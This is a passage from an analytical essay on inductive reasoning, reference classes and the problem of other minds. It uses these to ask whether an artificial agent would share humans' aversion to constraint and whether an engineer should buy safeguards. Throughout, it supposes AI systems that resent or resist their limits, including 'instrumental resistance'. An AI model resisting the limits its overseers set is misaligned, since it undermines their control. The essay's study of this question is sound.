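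On Norton's view, whether a few cases support a generalisation depends on facts particular to the subject, not on a universal rule. Requiring that the things belong to a uniform class doesn't give us such a rule, because unless we mention particular facts about bismuth and wax, "uniform" can only mean that the rule works for that class. Even these facts can have exceptions. Samples of an element usually share a melting point, but sulphur has several forms with different melting points. According to *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, such a fact gives us a reason to believe that our sample represents the whole population within a fairly narrow margin, though later evidence could overturn that reason.

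We also need such facts to decide which properties to generalise. Marie Curie had about a tenth of a gram of radium chloride when she generalised about the shape of its crystals. Her sample was also in Paris, but that gave her no reason to think all radium chloride was there. We have to be just as selective with the human example. Every general intelligence studied at length has a liver, but nobody expects a machine to have one, because we know what livers do and that a computer doesn't need one. We know far less about what an aversion to constraint depends on.

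Without facts like these, a list of similarities is weak support. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the Sun and spin as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they were inhabited. Reid knew of only one inhabited planet, so he couldn't tell whether moons or spinning had anything to do with life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses his argument as an example of very weak support, and adds that nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for arguments by analogy. We should expect there to be no such rule if Norton is right.

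A serious objection to the theory is that we learn the licensing facts by generalising too. Chemists inferred from samples that all samples of an element share their properties. That inference needs a further fact to license it, and that fact needs another. Norton holds that such a fact justifies an inference whether or not the scientist is aware of it, and in later work stresses that the fact has to be true. Scientists then don't need to know an endless series of facts, but of two scientists with the same evidence and the same reasoning, one could be justified and the other not, because of a fact that neither has checked.

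Norton also claims that his theory escapes David Hume's problem of induction, which is that we can't justify general rules of induction by their past success without already relying on them. Norton's theory has no general rules to justify. But this doesn't help the engineer much, because she can't use a licensing fact unless somebody has discovered it.

Norton rejects Bayesian methods, along with other formal theories, because they fit degrees of belief into a universal template. The marble model suggests that his approach and the Bayesian one are closer than this implies. Its formula is the same for every stack, but whether it gives 0.95 or 0.52 depends on α, which is a fact about the bags. On either approach, the engineer needs to find out how much intelligences vary.

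### Misjudging how much a group varies

People often misjudge when one example is enough to generalise, and they may be most inclined to assume uniformity where they know least. In a 1980 experiment by the psychologists Quattrone and Jones, described by Nisbett and colleagues, students at Princeton and Rutgers watched a video of a student making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and then predicted the choices of 100 participants. They generalised more from the student if they thought he came from the other university. Quattrone and Jones had predicted this, reasoning that people know how varied their own group is but can imagine that the members of another group are much alike.

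Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment at the University of Michigan, using Ohio State as the other university. The difference was about the same size, but it was only marginally significant because there were fewer participants. They also asked some of the students beforehand to list the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in the video. These students generalised more, apparently because they had just been thinking about what its students have in common. So how uniform a group seems to someone can depend on what they have in mind.

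The engineer has spent her life among humans and knows how much they can differ. If she reasons as these students did, she may assume that artificial minds are all much alike simply because she knows so little about them.

People can also give too much weight to what they have seen for themselves. In another of Nisbett and colleagues' experiments, students advised David, who was choosing between two colleges. His friends at the smaller one were happy there, while his friends at an Ivy League university had many complaints. David then spent a day at each, and he liked the university but not the smaller college. Of the students who read this version, 74% recommended the university. Others also read that David had chosen what to see by dropping a pencil on a list of classes and places, and only 56% of them recommended it.

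This is odd, because choosing at random makes David's visits better evidence. The pencil seems to have reminded the students that a day on campus is a small sample, but we have no similar reminder that humanity is a small sample of minds. We know the human mind from the inside and meet new examples of it every day, which may make it feel like much more than one case.

### Learning how much minds vary

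We can describe the human example in terms of marbles by treating each trait, such as aversion to constraint, curiosity or boredom, as a bag. Every independent kind of intelligence we study gives us one marble from each bag, black if that kind has the trait and white if it doesn't. A low α means that different kinds of intelligence tend to be alike on any given trait.

So far, we have drawn one marble from each bag, which can't show whether marbles in the same bag tend to match, however many bags we add. Kemp and colleagues illustrate this by simulating 64 draws spread over different numbers of bags, each of a single colour. In their model, 32 marbles from each of two bags supported fairly confident conclusions about those two bags but little about bags in general. Two marbles from each of 32 bags strongly supported the overhypothesis that most bags are uniform in colour. One marble from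 each of 64 bags provided no evidence about uniformity.

Psychologists could therefore study a thousand more human traits without learning anything about how much intelligences vary. A second, unrelated kind of intelligence would help at once, because it would give us a second marble from every bag we could test. Suppose it matched us on 19 traits out of 20. If the traits vary independently and β is 0.5 for each, this favours an α of 0.1 over an α of 20 by more than 8,000 to 1. If those were the only two candidates and the engineer had started out thinking them equally likely, she could raise her probability for a twenty-first trait, which she had seen only in humans, from 1/2 to about 0.95. If the second intelligence matched us on just 10 of the 20, the evidence would favour an α of 20 by tens of millions to one, and seeing the trait in humans would raise her probability only to 0.52.

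We would learn more from a second intelligence than Laplace's rule implies, because the rule fixes α in advance, while a second example would also help us estimate α. Octopuses and crows can serve as a second example for some traits, though their minds are much less general than ours.

Otherwise, the engineer has to borrow an overhypothesis from things that aren't minds, and it's hard to know which. Before the age of three, children seem to know that objects of the same kind tend to share a shape, while samples of the same substance don't. The rule for cups would mislead them about sand. Similarly, "intelligence" might be like "bismuth", a name for things whose common nature fixes many other properties, or like "wax", a convenient name for a variety of mixtures.

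Another risk is applying the right overhypothesis to the wrong group. If humans are one uniform kind and artificial minds another, they are like two unrelated urns, and knowing that all the balls in the second urn match doesn't tell us their colour.

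## Which class an artificial mind belongs to

To use a base rate, the engineer has to decide what her machine is an example of. A reference class is the class whose base rate we use to judge a particular case, and every case belongs to many classes. The logician John Venn pointed out this difficulty in the nineteenth century with the example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). If we want to know Smith's chance of living to sixty-one, we get a different estimate from the records of fifty-year-old Englishmen than from the records of people with consumption.

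The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named this the problem of the reference class, advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. If we have good records of fifty-year-old Englishmen with consumption, we should use those rather than records of fifty-year-old Englishmen in general, because they reflect more of what we know about Smith. But a narrower class contains fewer cases. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) imagine an insurer estimating how likely a customer called Alice is to die within a year. If it looks only at past customers exactly like her, it won't find any.

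Reichenbach's advice also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert take an example from a well-known puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only 10 paid to get in. Ten of the crowd are Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.99 if we go by the whole crowd, 0.1 if we go by the scouts and 0.33 if we go by the Canadians. Nobody else there is both Canadian and a scout, so we have no statistics for the narrower class. (As it happens, these numbers prove that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of the payers must be both. The puzzle works if eleven people paid.)

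This may look like a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every useful account of probability:

- If probability is the share of equally possible cases that are favourable, it depends on how we list the cases.
- If it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, it depends on how we describe the set-up.
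- If it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, we have to say which evidence.
- If it is a degree of belief, and any consistent set of beliefs will do, the problem goes away, but so does any guidance about what to believe. If our beliefs should follow known frequencies, we have to choose which ones.

*Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (Devanesan, 2023) applies the same reasoning to medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat probabilities as credences about individual patients. Devanesan replies that doctors would still have to decide which facts should constrain those credences.

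Hájek thinks part of the puzzle disappears if we accept that a probability is always relative to a description. The probability of aversion given that the machine is software can differ from the probability given that it learned from human text, and both can be correct. He concedes that we still don't know which to rely on when we have to act.

### Six possible classes

Suppose that the engineer's machine is a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own. She could put it in any of these classes:

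| Class | What it suggests about aversion to constraint | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like minds | Very common | Detailed, but from one independent case |
| Evolved animals | Fairly common, if struggling against restraint counts | Many species, but struggling may come from fear or hunger |
| Goal-directed systems | Perhaps instrumental resistance, with no clear implication for aversion for its own sake | Many simple examples, such as chess engines, and few capable ones |
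| Software products | Almost unknown | A huge number of cases, nearly all very unlike an agent |
| Systems trained on human text | Talk of wanting freedom, and possibly more | A few years of cases, many of them closely related |
| All possible minds | Nothing, until someone decides how to weight them | None |

Software products are the class with the most data. Of the many spreadsheets that have existed, none is known to mind its row limit, but a spreadsheet makes no plans that a limit could frustrate. Systems trained on human text are much more like the artificial mind in question, but many of them share designs and training material, much as people share ancestors, so they are not independent examples.

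John Smith belonged to both classes, Englishmen and people with consumption. The engineer's machine is software and learned from human text, but it isn't an evolved animal. If she uses the rate for animals, she is drawing an analogy with a class that doesn't include her machine. That rate also varies among animals, since people have bred some of them to tolerate handling. She could widen the class to "agents shaped by some process of selection", but then she would need statistics for that wider class, and animals are only part of it.

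The class of "human-like minds" has a different problem. If membership requires human-like motives, the rate of aversion in the class is high, but she can't tell whether her machine belongs until she knows its motives. If membership requires only human-like conversation, the machine may well belong, but the rate is no longer the one psychologists found in humans.

Following Reichenbach, she would choose "goal-directed software trained on human text", which is narrower than any class in the table and clearly includes her machine. Whether the statistics for that class are reliable depends on how well researchers have tested existing agents and how much her machine resembles them.

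### The space of possible minds

Some writers think the widest class in the table should make us suspicious of nearly every prediction about AI. Aaron Sloman introduced the idea in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reports that Sloman wanted researchers to study how behaving systems resemble and differ from one another, instead of sorting the world into things with minds and things without. He thought the space of minds had many discontinuities. If so, a machine halfway to human ability may not have a temperament that is equally close to a human's.

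The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the space of possible minds as a huge map. A tiny circle in one corner holds all humans, a slightly larger one holds all biological life, and the rest is minds in general. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* warns against picturing artificial intelligences as a strange tribe across the river and asking about its customs. "Artificial intelligence" refers to everything outside the human circle, so it covers many different kinds of thing, like "wax" rather than "bismuth" in Norton's example. The answer to most questions about what AIs are like therefore depends on the design.

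Arbital calculates that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. Any one of them could disprove a claim that every mind has some property, or prove a claim that at least one mind has it. So we should doubt claims that all minds resist constraint, and also claims that none could.

The conclusion about "all" is probably right. Yampolskiy observes that someone could create a system with no final goals of its own, which wouldn't be very motivated to do anything, and it's hard to see why such a system would fight its limits. But one plausible counterexample like this is stronger evidence against the universal claim than the number of designs is. Suppose that aversion to constraint depends on just three of the billion choices, and that a mind has it only if all three go a particular way. Then one design in eight has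 the trait, and the proportion would be the same if there were only a hundred choices. If the trait depended on none of the choices, every design could have it, however many designs there were. The designs aren't independent chances for the claim to be false, because those that match on the few choices that matter will either all have the trait or all lack it.

Arbital allows that we can still ask what most minds are like. To answer, we need a measure, a rule for how much each design counts, and the space of possible minds doesn't come with one. Yampolskiy treats minds as computer programs and proves that there are infinitely many. He starts with a mind whose favourite number is *N*, copies it with the number changed to *N* + 1, and repeats the step forever.

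We can do this with a mind that is averse to constraint and with one that isn't, which gives us infinitely many of each. If we list them alternately, half the minds on the list are averse. If we put two non-averse minds after each averse one, a third are averse, although both lists contain the same minds. We also can't give every mind the same probability, because over infinitely many minds any positive probability would add up to more than 1, and zero would add up to zero.

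We could get a definite answer by giving simpler designs more weight, for example by halving a design's weight for each extra bit in its program. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, so we would have to choose one. We would also need a reason to think the weights are related to which minds will exist.

Engineers don't choose designs at random. Almost all of the about 10^143 ways to fill a 100-character line with letters and spaces are gibberish, yet the next book we open will almost certainly be readable because somebody wrote it to be read. Yampolskiy himself notes that the minds human engineers design are a tiny region of the space of possible minds, though probably the best explored. The small share of possible minds that are human is therefore very weak evidence of how different from us the next machine will be. Training on human writing may make a machine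 more like us, while developers who want an obedient tool may make it less so.

The argument is more useful to a designer than to a forecaster. Arbital suggests that if most minds have a property we dislike, we may be able to find an unusual design without it. Anyone who wants an AI that accepts limits has some reason to hope that one is possible, but the number of possible designs doesn't help them find it.

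### Strange intelligence

The machine's abilities may seem to put it in the class of human-like minds. It can hold a conversation, pass examinations and write a persuasive letter, and only humans are otherwise known to do all this. Humans dislike being told what to do, so one might expect the machine to dislike it too.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give reasons to resist this step. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They deny that we can rank all minds on a single scale, because there are so many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. They contrast "familiar" human intelligence with AI, which is likely to be "strange", combining superhuman performance at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make.

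Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the IQ test as an example. Among humans, a high score may at best correlate with a wider set of abilities, and they note that critics dispute even this. Language models can score above the human average, but that alone doesn't show that they have the other abilities we would expect in a person with the same score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to failures, so a ridiculous mistake on one task isn't enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence.

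They also distinguish two kinds of familiarity. A mind is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. An image-recognition program can be outwardly familiar without being inwardly familiar. It may label ordinary photographs much as we would, then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle after someone makes a change too subtle for people to notice. In a 2019 paper that they discuss, Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues found that these programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This explains why a program can agree with us about ordinary photographs but disagree about altered ones.

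Chilson and Schwitzgebel write about abilities, but it seems reasonable to extend their view to motives. Developers deliberately train and test machines for human-like abilities, and even those come in unfamiliar combinations. We should be at least as cautious about a motive that nobody set out to produce. A machine may protest about a rule as a person would, but how it will behave under a new kind of rule depends on why it protested.

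A machine's strangeness removes one reason to expect it to be like us, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect it to differ in any particular respect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel stress that AI has a different physical basis, goals imposed by its makers and no evolutionary history. But they also mention that flight evolved separately in several lineages, using different anatomy. If something about acting in the world favours resistance to limits, very different minds might develop it separately too.

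### Weighting several classes

When no single class is clearly right, the engineer can use several and give each a weight. In the simplest interpretation, a weight is her credence that the class's base rate is the right one for her machine. The weights must then add up to 1, and she multiplies each base rate by its weight and adds the results to get her credence in aversion.

In this example, aversion to constraint has a frequency of 0.95 among human-like minds, 0.5 among systems trained on human text and 0.05 among software products. These numbers are all assumptions, since nobody has measured the rates.

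| Assumed weights (human-like, trained on text, software) | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.19 + 0.15 + 0.025 | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.475 + 0.15 + 0.01 | 0.64 |

Two people can therefore agree about every frequency and still disagree about whether the machine is more likely than not to have the trait. In this example, the weights matter more than the middle frequency. Lowering that frequency from 0.5 to 0.3 would reduce either answer by only 0.06, but moving 0.3 of the weight from human-like minds to software would reduce it by 0.27.

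The cheap safeguard is worth buying at any probability above 0.05, so she should buy it under either set of weights. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, so this holds unless she gives software products all the weight. The expensive safeguard is worth buying only above 0.5. If she keeps a weight of 0.3 on systems trained on human text, the probability passes 0.5 once the weight on human-like minds is more than 0.35. She would have trouble defending 0.36 over 0.34, so she shouldn't treat the decision about the expensive safeguard as settled.

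Weighting doesn't remove the reference class problem, because she still has to decide which classes to include and how much each should count. But it makes her choices visible, so someone who disagrees can say which weight is wrong and why.

### Semi-informative priors

The forecaster Tom Davidson used several reference classes to answer a different question, how soon someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts by treating each year of research since 1956 as a failed trial. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance of success in the next 16 years, by 2036.

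Davidson rejects this result because Laplace's rule also implies that in 1956, before anyone had tried, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year. He keeps the method of updating but replaces 1/2 with a first-trial probability that he chooses by looking at similar projects. If it is 1/*N*, his preferred version of the rule gives the next year a chance of 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. The chance that the 16 years after the 64th failure all fail as well is

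(*N* + 63)/(*N* + 64) × (*N* + 64)/(*N* + 65) × … × (*N* + 78)/(*N* + 79) = (*N* + 63)/(*N* + 79)

and so the chance of success by 2036 is 16/(*N* + 79). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2, which gives 20%. If *N* is 300, the result is 4%.

To choose *N*, Davidson considered four classes of project:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
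|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

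The data were best for the mathematical conjectures, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. For the most relevant class, he had 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years, and he adjusted for successful fields being easier to think of than failed ones. The engineer has the same problem, because her best statistics are for the class that least resembles her machine.

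Davidson didn't find a precise formula useful for combining the classes. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with about 1/300 as his central estimate. After also counting trials by the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, and weighting the different versions by intuition, he arrived in 2021 at a forecast of 8% by 2036, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%. He calls the priors "semi-informative" because he deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems had come to the goal. He meant the result as a starting point for people to add that evidence to.

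A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide to the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone to give it a probability. The objection is fair if the model is taken literally, because research doesn't happen in separate attempts. Davidson defends the model by saying we can ignore the trials and read it as a probability distribution over how much total effort AGI will take. That answers the objection about trials, but the choice of 1/300 is just as subjective under this reading.

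The engineer could borrow the method's advice about how quickly to change her mind. Davidson would hold an opinion firmly if a case clearly belonged to one class whose members were much alike, and loosely if it fit several classes that gave different answers. The engineer's classes give values from 0.05 to 0.95, so she should be ready to revise her opinion quickly. But she shouldn't count the human example as new evidence, since the 0.95 already includes it.

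The other is to change the weights as results come in. Davidson gave each version of his model an initial weight, then adjusted it according to how well that version had predicted the failures so far. Suppose a thorough test finds no aversion to constraint in a machine of the same kind as the engineer's. This result had a probability of 0.95 under the class of software products and only 0.05 under the class of human-like minds, so Bayes' rule moves weight towards software. If the same class's rate applies to both machines, the engineer's credence that her own machine is averse to constraint falls from 0.37 to 0.17 with initial weights that favoured software, and from 0.64 to 0.30 with initial weights that favoured human-like minds. The test narrows the gap between the two answers from 0.27 to 0.13.

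### The dispute over the "outside view"

Davidson calls his approach an "outside view", a term he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A team estimating how long it will take to write a school curriculum can think through the steps ahead (the inside view) or find out how long other teams took (the outside view). Planners who take only the inside view often forget about the delays that other teams ran into.

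In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, complains that people now use the term "outside view" well beyond its original meaning, for analogies, extending a trend, deferring to experts and a general suspicion of anything that sounds weird. Some of these methods work better than others, and evidence that forecasters do well with one doesn't support the rest. He recommends dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

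In an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Kokotajlo argues that the outside view would work far better for understanding an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI capabilities) if we had already seen many takeoffs. He is replying to someone's claim that we have to use outside-view considerations because no one has ever seen one, which he says is backwards. The outside view would likewise work better for minds if we had more than one independent example.

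Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far. One found the distinction between inside and outside views extremely helpful in practice. Another said that if people give too much weight to particular outside views, we should tell them so, and that banning the words is a linguistic solution to a disagreement about method. Kokotajlo answered that he objected only to grouping the methods under one name, not to the methods themselves.

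His criticism applies to the argument about constraint. Two people can both claim to take the outside view, one saying that AI is just another software product and won't mind its limits, the other that intelligent beings resent control. Each has picked a class and made the choice sound respectable by calling it the outside view. If they had to state the class, its base rate and their reason for putting the machine in it, they would see that they disagree about the reason. Davidson's forecast meets this standard because he names his classes and says how much he trusts each one.

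Choosing a class becomes easier when there are many predictions to check. Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics alone can't settle the reference class for one individual, but they show that two forecasting models can't keep disagreeing about a large share of a population while both fit the evidence. The cases where the models disagree form their own class, and we can count the outcomes in it. Suppose the models predict average aversion rates of 0.37 and 0.64 for the same 200 new agents. Whatever the true rate is, at least one model is off by 0.135 or more, and we can correct it.

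To run this check on artificial minds, forecasters would need both sides to accept a test for aversion to constraint. They would also need agents that differ in design and training, not 200 copies of one language model with different instructions.

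## From one's own mind to another

The engineer's inference from humans to a machine resembles one that people make every day. Each of us knows only our own mind directly, but believes that billions of other people have minds much like it. Philosophers call the task of justifying this belief the problem of other minds, and their debate over it is the oldest about generalising from a single mind.

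John Stuart Mill gave the best-known answer in 1865. He asked how he knew that the walking, speaking figures around him had sensations and thoughts, and pointed to two similarities. Other people had bodies like his, and he knew from his own case that feelings depend on such a body. They also acted as he did, and he knew from experience that his own feelings caused such acts. Philosophers call this the argument from analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, Mill called analogy by itself an "inferior degree of inductive evidence", which only suggests a hypothesis for further observations to confirm.

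### The objection that it rests on one case

By the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers had turned against the argument because it generalises from a single case. Norman Malcolm is most often associated with this objection. John Dupré, whom Benham quotes in *Analogies and Other Minds*, compared the argument to finding a radio and concluding that all hard rectangular objects make complicated noises. *PASS symposium on Other Minds* (2003), a course handout, recounts another comparison from the philosopher John Wisdom. We might conclude from the lights and the clatter of cups behind a neighbour's blinds that the people there are having tea, but this wouldn't be convincing from someone who had never left their own house.

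A. J. Ayer replied that he had a huge number of observations, since he had noticed his own feelings and behaviour occurring together all his life. An older version (2005) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Other Minds* explains why this doesn't help. Ayer's observations support the conclusion that many instances of human behaviour accompany mental states, which could be true even if half the people we meet had no minds.

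Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson defended the argument in 1972 while accepting that it uses one case. They argued that we need many cases only when one isn't enough to establish a causal link, and that our own case is enough. For example, a woman who touches a hot pan and a cold one feels pain and pulls her hand away only when she touches the hot one. Watching a single mind for years can therefore teach us a lot about what causes what within it.

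Hyslop corrected this defence in 1995 by relying on the safer assumption that like causes have like effects. Our brain states cause our feelings, other people have similar brain states, and so they probably have similar feelings. If we instead reason that other people's winces must have the same cause as ours, we assume that like effects have like causes, which is false because a wince could have a purely physical cause. Hyslop's correction repairs the argument for people but makes it useless for a machine, which has no brain states. To infer feelings from a machine's conversation, however good, we would again have to assume that like effects have like causes.

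Benham also thinks that the one-case objection confuses the size of a sample with how representative it is. The strength of an analogy depends on how many relevant similarities and differences there are. He admits that it's hard to say which similarities are relevant. He and his table are the same distance from San Diego, and neither is identical to the number 3, but nobody takes this as a reason to think that the table is conscious.

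Malcolm's deeper objection, which he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein, was that we don't learn what pain is from our own case. Wittgenstein compared the idea that we do to explaining "it's five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it's the same time there as it is here when it's five o'clock. That doesn't tell us what it would be for the sun to have a time of day. Someone who says that a machine feels confined, just as we do, may be making the same mistake. The objection doesn't affect reactance (wanting an option more once someone has forbidden it), because we can test for that in anything that makes choices.

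### How two minds are related

In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober (2000) asks whether knowing our own case adds anything to what we can learn about other people's minds from their behaviour. This is a different question from whether we can know that other people feel pain, which their behaviour might be enough to settle. The engineer is asking Sober's question about artificial minds, namely whether the human example adds anything to what we can learn from their behaviour.

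Some inferences from our own case seem sensible and others silly. When Sober drinks, it's usually because he's thirsty, and it's reasonable to think the same of others. He walks down State Street at lunchtime because he craves spicy food, but it would be silly to think everyone else is there for that reason. He can expect other people to have belly buttons, but not purple bow ties like his. The number of observations doesn't explain the difference, because even thousands of observations of his own mind are a sample of only one mind, and the question is how he could use them to learn about another.

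Sober's answer begins with a dispute about ravens. Carl Hempel thought that, for someone who knew nothing else about the world, logic alone made a black raven evidence that all ravens are black. I. J. Good replied that such a person couldn't say what the raven was evidence for, and that with the right background knowledge a black raven can even count against the claim. Suppose an island has 1,000 birds. Either 10 of them are ravens, all black, or 101 are ravens, 100 black and one white. If we catch a bird at random, it is 10 times as likely to be a black raven in the second case (100/1,000 against 10/1,000), so catching a black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black.

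Sober agrees with Good that evidence supports a hypothesis only given some background assumptions. So our having a mental state when we behave in a certain way is, by itself, no reason to think that anyone else does. We also need an assumption that connects our own mind to the other one, and for living things evolution can supply it.

### Parsimony and common ancestry

Biologists often reconstruct family trees by looking for the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Sparrows and robins have wings and crocodiles don't. If the common ancestor of all three was wingless, a tree that groups the two birds together requires wings to have evolved only once, while a tree that groups robins with crocodiles requires at least two changes.

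Sober applies this method to minds. Suppose humans and another species both show some behaviour, B. In humans, an internal mechanism, M, produces B, but a different mechanism, A, could also produce it. Their distant ancestor had neither mechanism and didn't show B. If the other species also has M, then M may have evolved only once, before the two lineages separated. If the other species has A instead, M and A must have evolved separately, which requires at least two changes. The hypothesis that both species have M is therefore more parsimonious.

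The primatologist Frans de Waal uses this argument to defend explaining animals' behaviour by mental states like ours. The argument conflicts with C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that psychologists should explain what an animal does by a "lower" mental faculty whenever they can. Sober observes that this rule reduces the risk of crediting animals with abilities they lack only by increasing the risk of overlooking abilities they have. Morgan thought the simplest hypothesis was that animals are just like us, and he meant his rule to counteract it.

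The argument depends on both species having inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. Suppose the species between them on the tree don't show B, and the simplest history is that B evolved twice. Two changes then occurred whatever the mechanisms are, so "both have M" is no more parsimonious than "one has M and the other has A". This is why we shouldn't conclude that slave-making ants have the same motives as human slave-owners.

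Sober describes two other situations in which parsimony doesn't help. If we find that different physical states produce the behaviour in the two species, "same mechanism" and "different mechanism" again require equal numbers of changes. We also can't use parsimony to attribute to another species an ability that we haven't seen it use. Humans have beliefs about other people's beliefs. To argue that chimpanzees do too, we would first have to find them doing something that requires such beliefs.

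People and rats both struggle when someone holds them down. If they inherited this behavior from a common ancestor, we have some reason to think the same mechanism causes it in both. But people also resent rules they have no wish to break. Unless rats do something that shows a similar resentment, parsimony gives us no reason to attribute it to them.

### From parsimony to probability

The simplest history may not be the true one, so Sober looks for a deeper justification in probabilities. He makes three assumptions: a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it, no probability is exactly 0 or 1, and lineages evolve independently after they separate. It follows that we are more likely to have M if the other species has M than if it has A. Finding M in ourselves is therefore evidence that the other species has it.

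For example, suppose the common ancestor was equally likely to have M or A, and each descendant kept the ancestor's mechanism with probability 0.9. The two descendants match if both kept it or both switched, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So the probability that we have M is 0.82 if the other species has M and 0.18 if it has A. Our having M is evidence that the other species has it too, with a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6 to 1.

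With more distant relatives, each lineage has had more time to change. If the probability of keeping the ancestor's mechanism is only 0.6, the corresponding figures are 0.52 and 0.48, and the ratio falls to about 1.1. De Waal had said that the argument is strongest for close relatives. Sober shows that this follows from the probabilities when lineages evolve at similar rates, but not in every case.

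Sober has shown only that, on his assumptions, the likelihood ratio is above 1. He doesn't estimate how strong the evidence is in real cases, and the probability that the other species has M also depends on the prior.

### Minds without a common ancestor

Ancestry supports this argument because it is a common cause, something that influences both minds and makes them tend to match. Sober lists other common causes. Children are more likely to speak Korean if their parents do, though they don't inherit the language genetically. Students of the same teacher resemble one another without being related. If flu is spreading through a town, one resident's flu is evidence that her neighbour has it too.

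Aliens that evolved separately have no ancestors in common with us. Sober speculates that we have no justification at all for reasoning from our own case to theirs, and would have to study their behaviour as we would study anything else. He thinks the same is arguably true of computers. Building them to produce certain behaviour gives us no reason to expect the mechanisms behind it to be like ours.

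Sober's conclusion about aliens seems too strong. Human traits can be evidence about alien traits even though no single event caused both. For example, we may be unsure whether growing up among rivals makes any intelligent creature resent limits. Finding that humans resent limits makes it somewhat more probable that rivalry has this effect, and therefore that aliens with rivals resent limits too. In the same way, if somebody filled two urns by the same unknown recipe, the contents of one are evidence about the contents of the other. Sober's view of computers has a similar gap, because his own list includes learning, and a machine can learn from people without descending from them.

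A sceptic who says that one mind can't tell us about another is claiming that the traits of the two minds are independent, which is as much a factual claim as saying that they are connected.

### A formula for shared causes

A simple calculation shows how much a connection between two minds matters. A shared cause is a factor that produces a trait in the known case and is also present in the new one. Let *s* be the probability that the machine has a shared cause that is sufficient for aversion to constraint, meaning that anything with the cause has the trait. Let *b* be the base rate of the trait among machines without such a cause. The machine can have the trait in two ways: the cause is present, with probability *s*, or the cause is absent and the machine has the trait anyway, with probability (1 − *s*)*b*. The total is

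*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*

If *b* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1, then *p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If *s* is 0.6, then *p* = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. These inputs are invented, but they show that two people who agree on the base rate can disagree about the machine because they disagree about what it has in common with us. The engineer's expensive safeguard is worth buying if *p* is above 0.5, which requires *s* to be above 0.375.

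| Base rate without the cause (*b*) | *p* if *s* = 0.1 | *p* if *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Nobody has measured the base rate. The answer depends mostly on it when a shared cause is unlikely, but hardly at all when one is likely.

The value of *s* depends on how sure we are that we have identified the trait's cause in humans and that the machine has that cause too. If the engineer is 75% sure of the cause and 80% sure that the machine would share it, *s* is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

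The answer of 0.68 holds only if the cause is sufficient, meaning that every machine with the cause has the trait. If only half of them do, perhaps because developers can train the trait away, we halve the first term of the formula and leave the second as it is. The answer then falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. The base rate also has to exclude machines with the cause, or we would count them twice.

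### Why the analogy weakens for AI

Babic and Wilson, who are pessimistic about detecting consciousness in AI, go through Mill's similarities one at a time. They consider only consciousness, in present AI systems and their likely successors.

Mill's first similarity was the body, and Babic and Wilson doubt that an AI system has one. The same model can run on many machines at once, which makes it more like a musical score than an animal, and its hardware may be spread over a large area. Putting the system into a robot wouldn't help, because we have no evidence linking any part of a robot to consciousness. They also consider "neural network" a misleading name, since these networks process information digitally and learn by a procedure they think has no counterpart in the brain.

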